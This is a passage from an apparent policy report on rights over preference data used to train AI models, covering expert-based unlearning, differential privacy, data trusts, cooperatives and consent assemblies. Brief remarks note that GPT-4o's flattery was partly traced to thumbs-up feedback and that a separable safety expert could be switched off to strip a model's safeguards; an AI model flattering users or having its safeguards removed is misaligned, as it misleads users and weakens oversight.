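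Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has seven billion parameters. The owner adds a new expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the developer can later combine them without training them together. The developer can also remove an owner's documents without retraining by deleting that owner's expert and router entry.

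The full model combined the public expert with seven others, trained on collections such as news, computer code and mathematics that stood in for private data. It had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

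The average score of 52.4 was measured after an optional last step, in which the developer tunes all the router entries together on public documents that resemble each owner's private ones. This step could leave a faint trace of an owner who later withdraws, because her documents determined which public documents the developer picked. Skipping it avoids that trace and lowers the average only slightly, to 51.3.

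Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could recover an owner's documents while the expert was still in use. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and gave the model the opening of each, with ten attempts to continue it. They counted a document as extracted if at least one attempt was 90 per cent similar to the original. The rate was 1.6 per cent for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7 per cent for the combined model. The public model, which had never seen the collection, scored 0.1 per cent, since some openings have an obvious continuation.

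A recovery rate of 0.7 per cent may be acceptable for mathematics, but among 1,000 donated accounts of abortion, it would mean that someone could recover seven women's stories. The researchers recommend that owners of private data train their experts with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one record or person.

### From document collections to preference judgments

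One annotator produces far too little data to train her own expert. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, or word fragments, while an annotator who made 2,000 comparisons of 500 tokens each would contribute one million. A developer could more realistically train an expert on the work of a group, such as the annotators at one vendor or the members of a cooperative. The group could then withdraw together, but if one member withdrew, the developer would have to retrain the expert without her data.

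A model's behaviour is also harder to isolate than its knowledge. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to post-training, with separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When the researchers froze the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, the new experts learned badly. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when it could change the layers that handle the model's vocabulary. The researchers therefore let each expert change some shared layers, and averaged the different versions of those layers when they combined the experts.

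The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and hardly affected mathematics or code. This suggests that a developer could switch off safety training without much effect on other skills. That is useful for honouring a withdrawal, but worrying if someone does it to remove the model's safeguards.

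Deleting an expert from this model would leave traces of its data in the averaged layers and in the router, which trains on a sample of every expert's data. A developer could average the shared layers again without the deleted expert and retrain the router, which needs only five per cent of the instruction data. But Morrison and colleagues tested only adding and upgrading experts, not removing them. They trained the experts on example answers and on tasks with checkable results, so the method remains untested on preference comparisons.

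### Juries of modelled annotators

A developer can model how each annotator judges instead of training experts by subject. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their system predicts how everyone in the pool would rate a new comment. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws many such juries from the pool and reports the median verdict.

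The juries that 18 online moderators chose changed 14 per cent of the classifications. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool's labels implied. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions missed individual ratings by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

In such a system, an annotator could ask never to serve on a jury again. This would remove her vote immediately but leave some of her influence, because the system learned about language and about groups of people from all 17,280 annotators together. The moderator also chooses the jurors, so annotators would have a right to withdraw from juries only if a rule let them decline to serve.

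Newer reward models make the part that belongs to each person very small. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the formula:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes answer y to prompt x. All the annotators share V, which contains a few directions in which people's preferences differ. Only w_u, a short list of weights, is specific to person u. Suppose answer A scores 2 higher than answer B on the first of two directions and 1 lower on the second. For someone who weights each direction at 0.5, A scores 0.5 higher overall, and they would choose it about 62 per cent of the time. For someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.4 lower overall, and they would choose it about 40 per cent of the time.

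*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses such models as a jury that votes on a chatbot's answers. The chatbot writes several candidates, each juror's model ranks them, and the user receives the winner. The main voting rule eliminates the least popular candidate in each round and passes its votes to the voters' next choices, so near-identical answers do not split the vote. Freedman wants to keep AI systems from locking in one generation's values, so the method regularly adds new jurors. When it adds a juror, it keeps V fixed and estimates only that juror's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough for this.

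The same procedure could make withdrawal much easier. Founding jurors helped determine V, so deleting their weights doesn't remove their influence on it, but jurors who joined later never affected V. A developer could therefore build V from people who had accepted permanent use, and add everyone else afterwards. Someone in the second group could leave completely by having her weights deleted, or stay and refuse to vote on certain subjects. If her views changed, she could replace her old weights by making a few new comparisons.

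However, a fixed V can represent only the kinds of disagreement that the founding jurors had. If they all cared about clarity and caution, but a later juror cares about religious duty, there may be no combination of weights that captures her view. The candidate answers also come from a policy model that earlier contributors helped to train, so the jury can choose among that model's answers but cannot undo its training. Freedman's test was a proof of concept with simulated annotators from different centuries.

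A juror's model may also misrepresent the juror. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two equally good answers a particular user would prefer, and reports that the best current models struggle. A contributor should at least be able to see how her model votes. This design makes her contribution easy to find and delete, but it is bad for privacy because the model predicts her views.

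Some developers may prefer not to know who made which judgments. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn the directions in which people disagree without any record of their identities. Its experiments used simulated control tasks, not chatbots. Anonymity protects contributors but prevents them from withdrawing their judgments later.

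Using a jury takes extra computation because the chatbot must write several answers to each question. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes alternatives for reward models that adapt to one user from about 50 examples. The developer can train a separate policy model for each user, or use the reward model to guide a shared policy model as it writes. Guiding or selecting answers keeps the person's preferences out of the policy model's weights, whereas training a separate model would put them back into the weights, where they are hard to remove.

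### Permission at the time of use

If a developer can choose jurors or experts for each request, it can also check whether they permit that use. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check for music, pictures and other creative work. Artists list their conditions in a consent registry and can change, revoke or time-limit them. Nothing outside the registry may be used. When a user makes a request, one software agent identifies the works and people it refers to, and another compares the request with the registry.

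In an example from Hutiri and colleagues, a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original songs but not with someone else's, so the system refuses and suggests a request it could accept. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how accurately such checks would work or settled who should run the registry. Users might also find ways around it.

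For preference data, the registry would instead have to check who the customer is and what the model is for, because users don't ask for answers in a particular annotator's style. If a military customer bought access, the system could leave out every annotator who had refused military use. This works only if the developer has kept contributions separate. With an ordinary model, the registry could block the customer altogether, but it couldn't remove one annotator's judgments from the answers.

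A shared registry would partly address the temporality problem that Pistilli and Trevelin describe. Companies using a model often have no access to its training data, they note, so they cannot go back to the people who contributed it to renew consent. The registry would let those companies check current permissions without holding the data.

People who donate testimony could benefit most from keeping contributions separable. A developer could store a woman's account of her abortion in a database instead of training on it, and let the model consult it only for purposes she has approved. If she withdrew, the developer would delete the account and the model would stop using it at once. Nothing from her account would be in the model's weights, though the model would learn less from it and answers already given would remain.

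### Privacy that makes each person's influence negligible

Differential privacy limits how much any person can affect the model in the first place. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for everything one person contributes. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set O of possible results,

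Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero. If a result had a 20 per cent chance with one set of judgments from the annotator, it could have at most about a 22 per cent chance with a completely different set. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn almost nothing about her choices. The researchers use a weaker version that protects only those choices and treats the prompts and answers as public.

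The simplest way to meet the standard is randomised response, in which the developer flips some of her choices at random before training. For someone with m judgments, it keeps each one unchanged with probability

e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

Each judgment counts for less as a person contributes more of them. With ε set to 1, a person who makes a single judgment has a 73 per cent chance that the developer records it correctly. If she makes 50, the chance falls to about 50.5 per cent for each. On average, the developer would record just over 25 of the 50 correctly, hardly more than if it had tossed a coin for each one.

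Zhang and colleagues developed a better method, which averages the effects of each person's judgments on the model, removes outliers, and adds noise to the combined result. They also prove a lower limit on the error of any method that gives this protection. The part of that limit due to privacy is proportional to 1/(n√m × ε), where n is the number of people and m is the number of judgments each person makes. Halving it takes either twice as many people or four times as many judgments from each person.

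The noise can be limited to one stage of training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects only the reward model and derives the policy model from it. In tests on Anthropic's published comparisons with a two-billion-parameter model, this worked better than earlier privacy-preserving methods.

Strong differential privacy hides what an annotator chose by ensuring that her choices have almost no effect on the model. A developer therefore cannot honestly promise her both this privacy and an individual say over the model. Removing outliers further reduces the influence of people with unusual views, because their judgments are the most likely to look like outliers.

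A defender can reply that one vote rarely changes the result of a national election either, yet voters still have a say together. The mathematics partly supports this. With ε at 0.1, the limit on one person's influence is a factor of about 1.1, but for 50 people who all judge alike it is e^5, or about 148, which is too loose to constrain them much. Large groups can therefore still influence a private model. This seems fair for millions of users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it fails for the only annotator who reads Basque, because the developer cannot both learn from her and protect her.

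Differential privacy does not count as removal. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that each record still has a small influence on the model, and that if no record had any, the model could learn nothing. A developer could reasonably argue that such a small influence isn't worth removing from a finished model, but a contributor who objects to a military customer may still want her records left out of the next model.

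### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ in what they cost and which rights they make practical.

| Design | Cost | Accuracy | Right it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, with each person's data in one shard | Many models to run; one to retrain when someone leaves | Bourtoule and colleagues lost under 2 points on simple tasks and 19 on a hard one | Exact withdrawal from a reward model |
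| One merged model per person | A short training run for each person, repeated when she leaves | Kuo and colleagues got poor results from a large merged model without masks | Exact withdrawal, if the developer has kept her data |
| Separate experts | A larger model to run; little or no retraining when an owner leaves | 49.1 for Morrison and colleagues, against 50.5 for full retraining | Withdrawal and limits on use, for groups |
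| Juries of modelled annotators | Several candidate answers for every question | Better than a standard model at predicting individuals, but still often wrong | Limits on use, a share in decisions and withdrawal of a vote |
| Consent registry | A check on every request | Untested | Limits on use |
| Differential privacy | Noise in training, so it needs many contributors | Falls as protection increases | Privacy, but no individual say |

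A developer could combine these methods, for example by using differential privacy for users' clicks, seating paid annotators on a jury they can leave, and keeping donated testimony in a database outside the model's weights. It would have to decide this before training and keep some link, such as a receipt code, between each annotator or donor and their contribution.

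## Trusts, cooperatives and assemblies that hold rights collectively

Training methods that keep contributions separate let one person withdraw, but her departure puts little pressure on the developer. If the annotator with 2,000 comparisons withdraws from a pool of 200,000, the developer can replace her work for $2,600. If 60 of 100 such annotators threaten to withdraw together, the developer would have to replace 120,000 comparisons for about $156,000, and might miss a training date while it recruits. To avoid that, it might accept conditions it would not discuss with one annotator, such as a ban on military use.

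Individual consent also leaves out people who never contributed. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, argue that one person's data often reveals something about others, so the harm can fall on a whole community. If 90 of a small church's 100 members rate answers about assisted dying, a developer could probably guess the views of the ten who refused to take part. The church might reasonably want to agree on a common position before anyone signs up.

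Several kinds of body could negotiate or decide for contributors.

| Body | Who belongs | What they hand over | Who decides | How a person leaves | What it can demand of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | People with rights over their data | Authority to use those rights | Trustees, under the trust's terms | By switching to another trust | Whatever data protection law gives its members, plus terms for new data |
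| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Data, or permission to license it | Members and their elected board | By resigning | Fees and conditions in a licence |
| Community licence | A community, through an organisation | Recordings, texts or judgments | The organisation | As the organisation allows | Compliance with the licence |
| Consent assembly | A random sample of a population | Nothing; they decide for others | A large majority of the assembly | By a personal opt-out | Only what the law makes binding |
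| Workers' organisation | Workers | Authority to bargain | Members and elected officers | By resigning | Pay and conditions, and possibly limits on use |

### Data trusts

In a trust, a trustee holds something valuable and must manage it for the beneficiaries. English courts developed the arrangement in the Middle Ages, partly for crusaders who had transferred their land before leaving and could not get it back under the ordinary law. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes putting people's data rights into trusts of this kind. Annotators who joined one would authorise its trustees to request their data, object to uses of it and negotiate with companies, while the data itself could stay where it was.

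The main attraction of a trust is the trustee's duty of loyalty. A trustee must serve the beneficiaries alone, which is a stricter duty than the reasonable care that negligence law requires. She may receive a salary but may not otherwise profit from the trust. If beneficiaries sue, she has to show that she acted in their interest, and a court can intervene. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company with its own commercial interest in the data cannot be the trustee, just as a doctor should not hold shares in a company whose drugs she prescribes. A platform like Outlier therefore could not act as trustee for its own annotators.

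Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims. One might seek the highest fees, and another might give data freely to medical research. Members could switch when their views changed. This works only if a trust can move its members' data and make companies delete it, and they acknowledge that European law supports this only in part. The right to erasure has exceptions. The right to move data to another service applies only if a company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, so a lab that relies on legitimate interest can refuse.

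It is unclear whether people in the EU can hand their data rights to a trustee. Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a non-profit body complain to a regulator or go to court on someone's behalf, but does not mention requests to access, erase or move data. Delacroix and Lawrence think national laws could fill the gap without breaching EU law. California lets people appoint an agent to make such requests, and the non-profit Consumer Reports runs an app, Permission Slip, that sends these requests to companies for its users.

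Pilots have not yet tested this kind of bargaining. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reported on three short projects about the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. It used "data trust" in a looser sense. Lawyers it commissioned doubted that trust law suited data, a view Delacroix and Lawrence dispute. The two later helped found the Data Trusts Initiative, which funded pilots involving family doctors' records, a study of Scottish births and the town of Brixham. These pilots produced designs and consultations, but none is known to have negotiated with an AI developer.

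A trust would save annotators much work, since one expert could send access requests for 1,000 members. But it couldn't obtain more than the law gives each member. If nothing about any member can be learned from a reward model, 1,000 erasure requests give no stronger claim to have its weights changed than one does. A trust seems more useful for testimony donors, who could place their stories with a trustee before any developer sees them. The trustee could then let a clinic use the stories but refuse a debt-collection firm.

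Getting people to join would be difficult. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts might help only people who already think about their data, and suggest enrolling everyone else in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries enrol people in pensions. Members could opt out easily and would receive regular reminders of the alternatives. Platforms could also enrol annotators by default when they register, though someone other than the platform should choose the default trust.

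### Data cooperatives

A data cooperative relies on its members' votes more than on a trustee's duty. MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative founded in 2015, is one of the longest-running. People keep copies of their health records in accounts that only they can open, and they decide for each study whether to share any data. They can also become members and vote on how the cooperative is run. Thousands of people have used one of its apps to record hay fever symptoms for researchers.

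Salus Coop, in Catalonia, uses a standard licence instead of asking members to decide on each study. The licence requires researchers to work on health, for a non-profit purpose, and to share their results openly. Members can cancel their permission later. A similar licence would suit annotators, who could agree to a few conditions once instead of reading a new form for every task.

Two other cooperatives, Driver's Seat and The Good Data, have closed. Driver's Seat let ride-hailing and delivery drivers in the United States pool records of their trips and pay, showed them what they really earned per hour, and sold combined figures to public agencies. The Good Data, a British cooperative, sold its members' browsing data and gave part of the proceeds to charity.

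Cost is probably one reason such bodies close or stay small. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a service connecting data owners with users has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year, mainly for staff. A cooperative that kept a tenth of its members' sales would need €2.5 million in sales a year to cover that. At $1.30 per comparison, and treating euros and dollars as equal, that is about 1.9 million comparisons, or five of the $500,000 contracts that Lambert calls small. A large vendor can sell that many, but 100 annotators who produce 200,000 comparisons between them would need grants, volunteers, a much higher price or a larger organisation to share costs with.

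A patient can ask a hospital for a copy of her records and offer it to researchers, but an annotator on Mechanical Turk or Outlier has already transferred ownership of her work, so she has little left to license. Annotators would therefore have to sell their work through a cooperative from the start, and the cooperative would compete with the existing platforms.

### European rules for data intermediaries

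The EU tries to encourage such bodies through the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The Act regulates data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want it. These services must stay neutral and may not exploit the data themselves. The Act lists data cooperatives as one type, and describes them as helping members understand a proposed use, agree on conditions and negotiate before giving permission. It also offers a label to data altruism organisations, which are non-profits through which people let others use their data for purposes such as medical research.

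The European Commission had expected 100 to 150 intermediaries to register, but only 27 had done so by November 2025. Governments were partly to blame, because many had not named the authorities that were supposed to supervise the intermediaries. The Commission began proceedings against 18 member states over this in May 2024, and six still hadn't named them 18 months later.

Complying with the rules also costs money. An intermediary must offer its service through a separate legal entity, and half of the respondents at a meeting of the EU's data advisory board called this especially burdensome. Some services complained that they could not enrich data or combine it across sectors, which might have earned them income. In a public consultation, respondents named legal and administrative complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic data sharing, followed by low trust and a lack of stable funding.

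The Digital Omnibus, which would also change the rules on AI training, would make registration voluntary and drop the requirement for a separate entity. The Commission estimates that this would save each service about €40,000 a year and attract 21 to 36 new services. But its estimate of new services assumes that 150 already exist, the number it once hoped for, when there are only 27. The same percentage growth from 27 would add only about four to six.

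A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would replace legal separation with "functional separation", so a company could run an intermediary alongside its other services if it kept the two apart internally. The draft would also drop a planned European consent form for data altruism. Parliament may want something different, since two of its committees have drafted their own new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

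The Commission concedes that its changes could weaken oversight, transparency and users' trust, but expects the effect to be small because the market is small. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, is more worried and argues that the package as a whole shifts control towards companies that hold data, partly because of the lighter rules for data intermediaries and data altruism. For annotators, the danger would be a data-work vendor opening an "independent" data service for its workers within the same company. Legal separation makes such a conflict of interest easier to see, though it doesn't completely prevent it.

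Neither version of the Act gives annotators much more bargaining power. The Act regulates how intermediaries behave but does not oblige developers to deal with them. Cheaper registration would help a cooperative survive its first year, but the cooperative would still have to find a lab that wants its members' work enough to accept their terms.

### Community licences and royalties

Some communities have set terms for the use of their data without waiting for a law. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud, and in ten days more than 2,500 of them recorded over 300 hours of Māori speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition. It regards itself as their guardian rather than their owner, and controls access through its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. It gives access to people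 who respect Māori values, stay within what speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori.

This approach could work well for preference data in a small language. A Basque broadcaster could collect judgments on medical or moral questions and license them to developers that promise to release a usable Basque model. Speakers would gain a model that none of them could buy with an individual royalty. But they would depend on the broadcaster to represent them fairly, because it would make the decisions under the licence and individual speakers would be entitled only to what the licence specifies.

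Te Hiku's licence covers only its own recordings, so Te Hiku could not control what a company found elsewhere. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on audio gathered from the web that included more than 1,300 hours of Māori. Preference data is a little safer from this kind of collection, because most of it never appears on the public web.

In 2025 the Mozilla Foundation opened the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for such arrangements. Organisations can publish datasets there, set the terms and decide who may use them, so each community doesn't have to build its own website and write its own licence. The platform also hosts Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recorded by volunteers. Those volunteers gave up their rights in the recordings so that anyone could use them, and the platform can't restore control over copies that people have already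 downloaded.

Karya, an Indian non-profit, promises its workers royalties on resold datasets and pays them about $5 an hour, far more than the local minimum wage. There appears to be no public figure for the royalties they have received.

Such royalties are unlikely to become large. If contributors shared a tenth of each resale, as in the earlier example, the annotator would match her original $2,600 only after buyers had paid $2.6 million for a dataset that cost $260,000 to collect. Most preference data goes out of date before then, because developers want comparisons of their newest models' answers. Karya's workers have evidently gained much more from their hourly pay than from the promise of resale royalties.

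### Consent assemblies

Trusts and cooperatives work for people who join them, but a user who once clicked thumbs-up is unlikely to join one. If the developer has separated her click from her account, it can't ask her permission again. For situations like this, Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, in which a randomly selected group decides for everyone. They base these on citizens' assemblies, which Ireland used before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion.

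A regulator or company would first submit a written request to use data for a particular purpose. The organisers would then follow these steps.

1. They invite 10,000 to 30,000 people, and draw lots among those who accept to select between 30 and 200 members who match the population in age, gender, income and so on. They may also balance the group by how much people care about privacy.
2. The company explains its plan, and independent lawyers and engineers give their view of it.
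3. Members debate in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator, and can negotiate conditions with the company.
4. The assembly accepts the request, accepts it with conditions or rejects it. Only a recommendation with at least 75 per cent support goes forward.
5. If the technology or the law changes, the organisers convene a new assembly with new members.

A 75 per cent threshold is less demanding than it sounds. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of earlier assemblies in which three quarters of the proposals won more than 90 per cent support and nine in ten won more than 70 per cent. The threshold would therefore have blocked between a tenth and a quarter of them. It is unclear whether questions about data would produce as much agreement.

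Two invented cases illustrate the procedure. In one, a data protection authority asks whether websites may collect data by default to improve their design. The assembly allows this except for advertising experiments and the design of addictive features. People who use accessibility tools meet separately because the data affects them differently.

The other case is closer to AI training. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for photographs that users uploaded years earlier, before they could have foreseen image generators. The assembly includes people who never had an account, since they may appear in other people's pictures. Women and racialised people hold an additional assembly because AI systems have often harmed them. The main assembly refuses the offer, arguing that the old permission did not cover the new technology.

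These cases are useful for working out a procedure, but Kyi and colleagues wrote the outcomes themselves. An outside expert reviewed the cases for realism. There is no known field trial of a consent assembly, so there is no evidence yet on what one would cost, whether real members would understand the technical details, or whether companies would respect a refusal.

Consent under the GDPR must be specific and come from the individual, so an assembly cannot give it on a person's behalf. Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly could instead recommend default settings that each person can change. Industry codes of conduct under the GDPR could adopt the assembly's decisions, or legislators could eventually add collective consent as a legal basis.

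User feedback would be a good subject for a first trial of an assembly, which could decide whether a thumbs-up should release a whole conversation for training or only the rated answer. An assembly would be less suitable for paid comparisons, because a random group of citizens has no obvious right to decide what happens to annotators' work. An assembly that decides the content of a model's rules comes close to the representative panel that Coyne's authority account calls for.

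### What data workers ask for

Organisations of data workers could also negotiate over models, but so far they mostly ask for other things. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second shift playing invented characters in sexual chats. Asia describes insomnia, trauma and damage to family life. The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

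Data Workers United, a new international network, has similar aims. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that more than 100 people attended its online launch in late November. Its members come from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States, and the research institute DAIR and the Berlin group Superrr support it. Over two years it plans to offer training, help with labour disputes and build a network, with a world congress in autumn 2027. Workers at the launch asked for visibility and recognition, and DAIR's Milagros Miceli spoke of fighting for pay, protection and respect, but Dachwitz reports no demand for control over models.

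Many of the data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* were concerned about how their work is used, not only about their pay. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 74 per cent were concerned that AI spreads disinformation, 54 per cent worried about surveillance, and 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. A survey by a union may attract workers who are already dissatisfied.

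The same survey suggests why pay comes first. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 30 per cent were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Workers can want both better pay and continuing rights, and ask first for what they need most urgently. But a sceptic could say that continuing rights are a priority for academics and that workers would rather have the money, which is a good reason not to fund new rights out of wages.

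Some current demands of workers' organisations would make continuing rights possible later. Communications Workers of America calls for workers to be able to organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. Annotators who may not tell each other which client they work for can hardly agree on which clients to refuse. The Kenyan association's president has called for disclosure of clients and purposes, which would also help.

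Workers' organisations have an advantage over the other bodies because they can refuse future work. Annotators who stop work in the middle of a six-week delivery disrupt it immediately, while a trust that objects to the use of last year's comparisons has to rely on data protection law. Dachwitz mentions the first strikes by content moderators in Spain, and works councils at TikTok and at two outsourcing companies in Germany. Independent contractors are in a weaker position because competition law may treat a price agreement between them as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed platform workers bargain collectively over their working conditions. Terms for reusing their data might count as working conditions, but the guidelines were not written with data reuse in mind.

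### Capture, minorities and substitutes

Any organisation that speaks for contributors may come to serve someone else's interests. If only 100 of a cooperative's 1,000 members vote, 51 people can decide for all of them. A charity that pays an organisation's bills may influence its priorities without asking it to change them. Data Workers United, for instance, depends on money from a philanthropic organisation linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, though nothing suggests that this has affected its demands. Trust law offers the best protection, because members can take a disloyal trustee to court. But as Delacroix and Lawrence point out, members who win will recover little if the trustee has no money or insurance to pay compensation.

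Kyi and colleagues want a neutral body to run consent assemblies, to guard against pressure from companies. Their procedure is also weak because a company that is refused can revise its proposal and take it to a new assembly with new members. If each assembly had a one in five chance of accepting, a company that tried five times would have about a two in three chance of success. A waiting period of a few years, or a rule that the company must answer the previous assembly's objections, would reduce the problem.

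Collective decisions also bind people who disagree. Suppose a cooperative votes by 92 to 8 to license its members' judgments to a fertility clinic, and the eight object on religious grounds. Requiring 75 per cent approval would not block the licence. Kyi and colleagues propose separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, and let individuals opt out. Delacroix and Lawrence rely on members moving to another trust. An opt-out protects the eight people's consciences but removes their views from the clinic's model, which may then serve religious patients worse. They should at least be able to choose between leaving and staying to argue for conditions.

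The most serious objection is that developers can get their data elsewhere. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate, replacing the 120,000 comparisons in the earlier example would cost $156,000 with human annotators but only $1,200 to $2,400 with AI judgments. Threatening to withdraw comparisons of recipes or summaries would achieve very little. A developer can also move to a country where nobody has organised, as clothing companies have done for decades.

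But some contributors are hard to replace. Few people can judge medical answers in Basque, for example. Developers also still need human labels to check AI judges for bias, especially on contested moral questions, and a developer that says its model reflects the public's values needs members of the public to take part. Kyi and colleagues add that companies might welcome collective permission because it would simplify compliance and could give them more data than they get when most people refuse. Collective bodies therefore have the best prospects among experts, small language communities, testimony donors and participants in consultations. Most other annotators would probably gain more from a union that negotiates their hourly rate.

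### Terms for a cooperative of annotators

No cooperative is known to license preference data for alignment training, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the 100 annotators form one, keep the rights in their work and supply 200,000 comparisons to a lab. Their licence and the cooperative's own rules might include the following terms.

- **Length.** The lab may train one named reward model, and policy models that use it, if training starts within 12 months. It may keep the finished models in service for three years.
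- **Barred uses.** The lab and its customers may not use the models for weapons or to monitor individuals, and the lab may not resell or publish the comparisons.
- **Voting.** Each member has one vote, however many comparisons she supplied, while income follows the volume of work. A simple majority can renew existing terms. Any new use needs 75 per cent, and at least half the members must vote.
- **Small groups.** If most of the judgments in a language or on a religious question come from one group, that group also has to agree to a new use of them.
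- **Leaving.** A member may resign, or stay out of a single licence. The cooperative then leaves her records out of the next delivery, but finished models stay as they are.
- **Renewal.** The lab needs a new licence before it trains another model on the comparisons.
- **Breach.** If the lab breaks the terms, it must pay a fixed sum and stop using the reward model and the policy models trained with it.

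The three-year limit applies to finished models, which an expiry date on the records alone would not cover. Labs often replace their models within three years, so the limit should have little effect on them. The ban on weapons would affect the lab more. If the lab took on a military client, it would have to supply that client with a model trained without the cooperative's data. This would be expensive with an ordinary model, but cheaper if the lab had used the data only to train a separate expert that it could switch off, as FlexOlmo's design allows.

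Successor models trained on the current model's outputs are the hardest point to negotiate. The annotators might want the renewal clause to cover these models too, but a lab with 20 suppliers would then need 20 permissions for every new model, and any one supplier could block it. A more realistic clause would require the lab to tell the cooperative about such successors and bar the same uses for them, without another vote or fee.

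If the lab paid 15 per cent of the original price to use the comparisons again, the cooperative would receive $39,000, or $390 for each annotator before costs. If 40 members opted out of the renewal, the lab would get 120,000 comparisons and pay $23,400. Neither payment would support an organisation with fixed costs of €250,000 a year, so the annotators would do better to start as a branch of an existing union or cooperative that has an office and a lawyer. They could offer the first licence to a lab that needs something scarce, such as medical judgments in Basque, and see which terms it accepts.

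## Keeping models reproducible and open to audit when data can be withdrawn

When a member of the hypothetical cooperative resigns, the lab leaves her records out of its next model but keeps the current one in service. If she also has a right to erasure, the lab must delete her records, so anyone who later audits the current model will find part of its training data missing. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason not to let contributors withdraw, but its strength depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

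### What each kind of check needs

To reproduce a model exactly, a researcher needs the same data in the same order, along with the code, the settings and the starting weights. Suppose the lab trained its reward model on the 200,000 comparisons in random batches of 64, adjusting the weights once per batch. One pass through the data takes 3,125 steps. The chance that a batch contains at least one of the annotator's 2,000 comparisons is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent, so her judgments affected about 1,480 steps. Once the lab deletes them, nobody can rerun those steps or reproduce the final weights.

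Scientists rarely need identical weights. They usually want to know whether a finding holds, such as whether a new method makes reward models more accurate, and they can nearly always test that as well with 198,000 comparisons as with 200,000. Exact reproduction matters more when an auditor doubts the developer's account of how it trained a model. If the auditor retrains the model without the deleted records and gets different weights, either the missing data or a false account could explain the difference.

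An audit for bias requires information about who judged what. If a reward model gives low scores to answers about prayer, the auditor will want to check whether any religious annotators judged such answers and whether they judged them differently from other annotators. The auditor needs each person's background and a code that links that person's judgments, but not names. A lab that removes both the background and the code to protect privacy prevents this audit, just as deleting the records would.

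Investigating an incident may require records that are several years old. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a patient dies, an investigator may need the records of a pharmacist who judged answers about that medicine during training. They could show whether she made a mistake, whether the labelling instructions misled her, or whether the reward model generalized incorrectly from sound judgments. If she has withdrawn and the lab has deleted the records, the investigator can't tell which happened. Deletion could therefore benefit a pharmacist who wants to hide a mistake or a lab that expects a lawsuit.

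Some investigations can be done without individual records. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's flattery on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because it knew it had added that signal in the update. It presumably reached this conclusion without studying any one person's clicks.

### What the EU's AI Act makes developers keep

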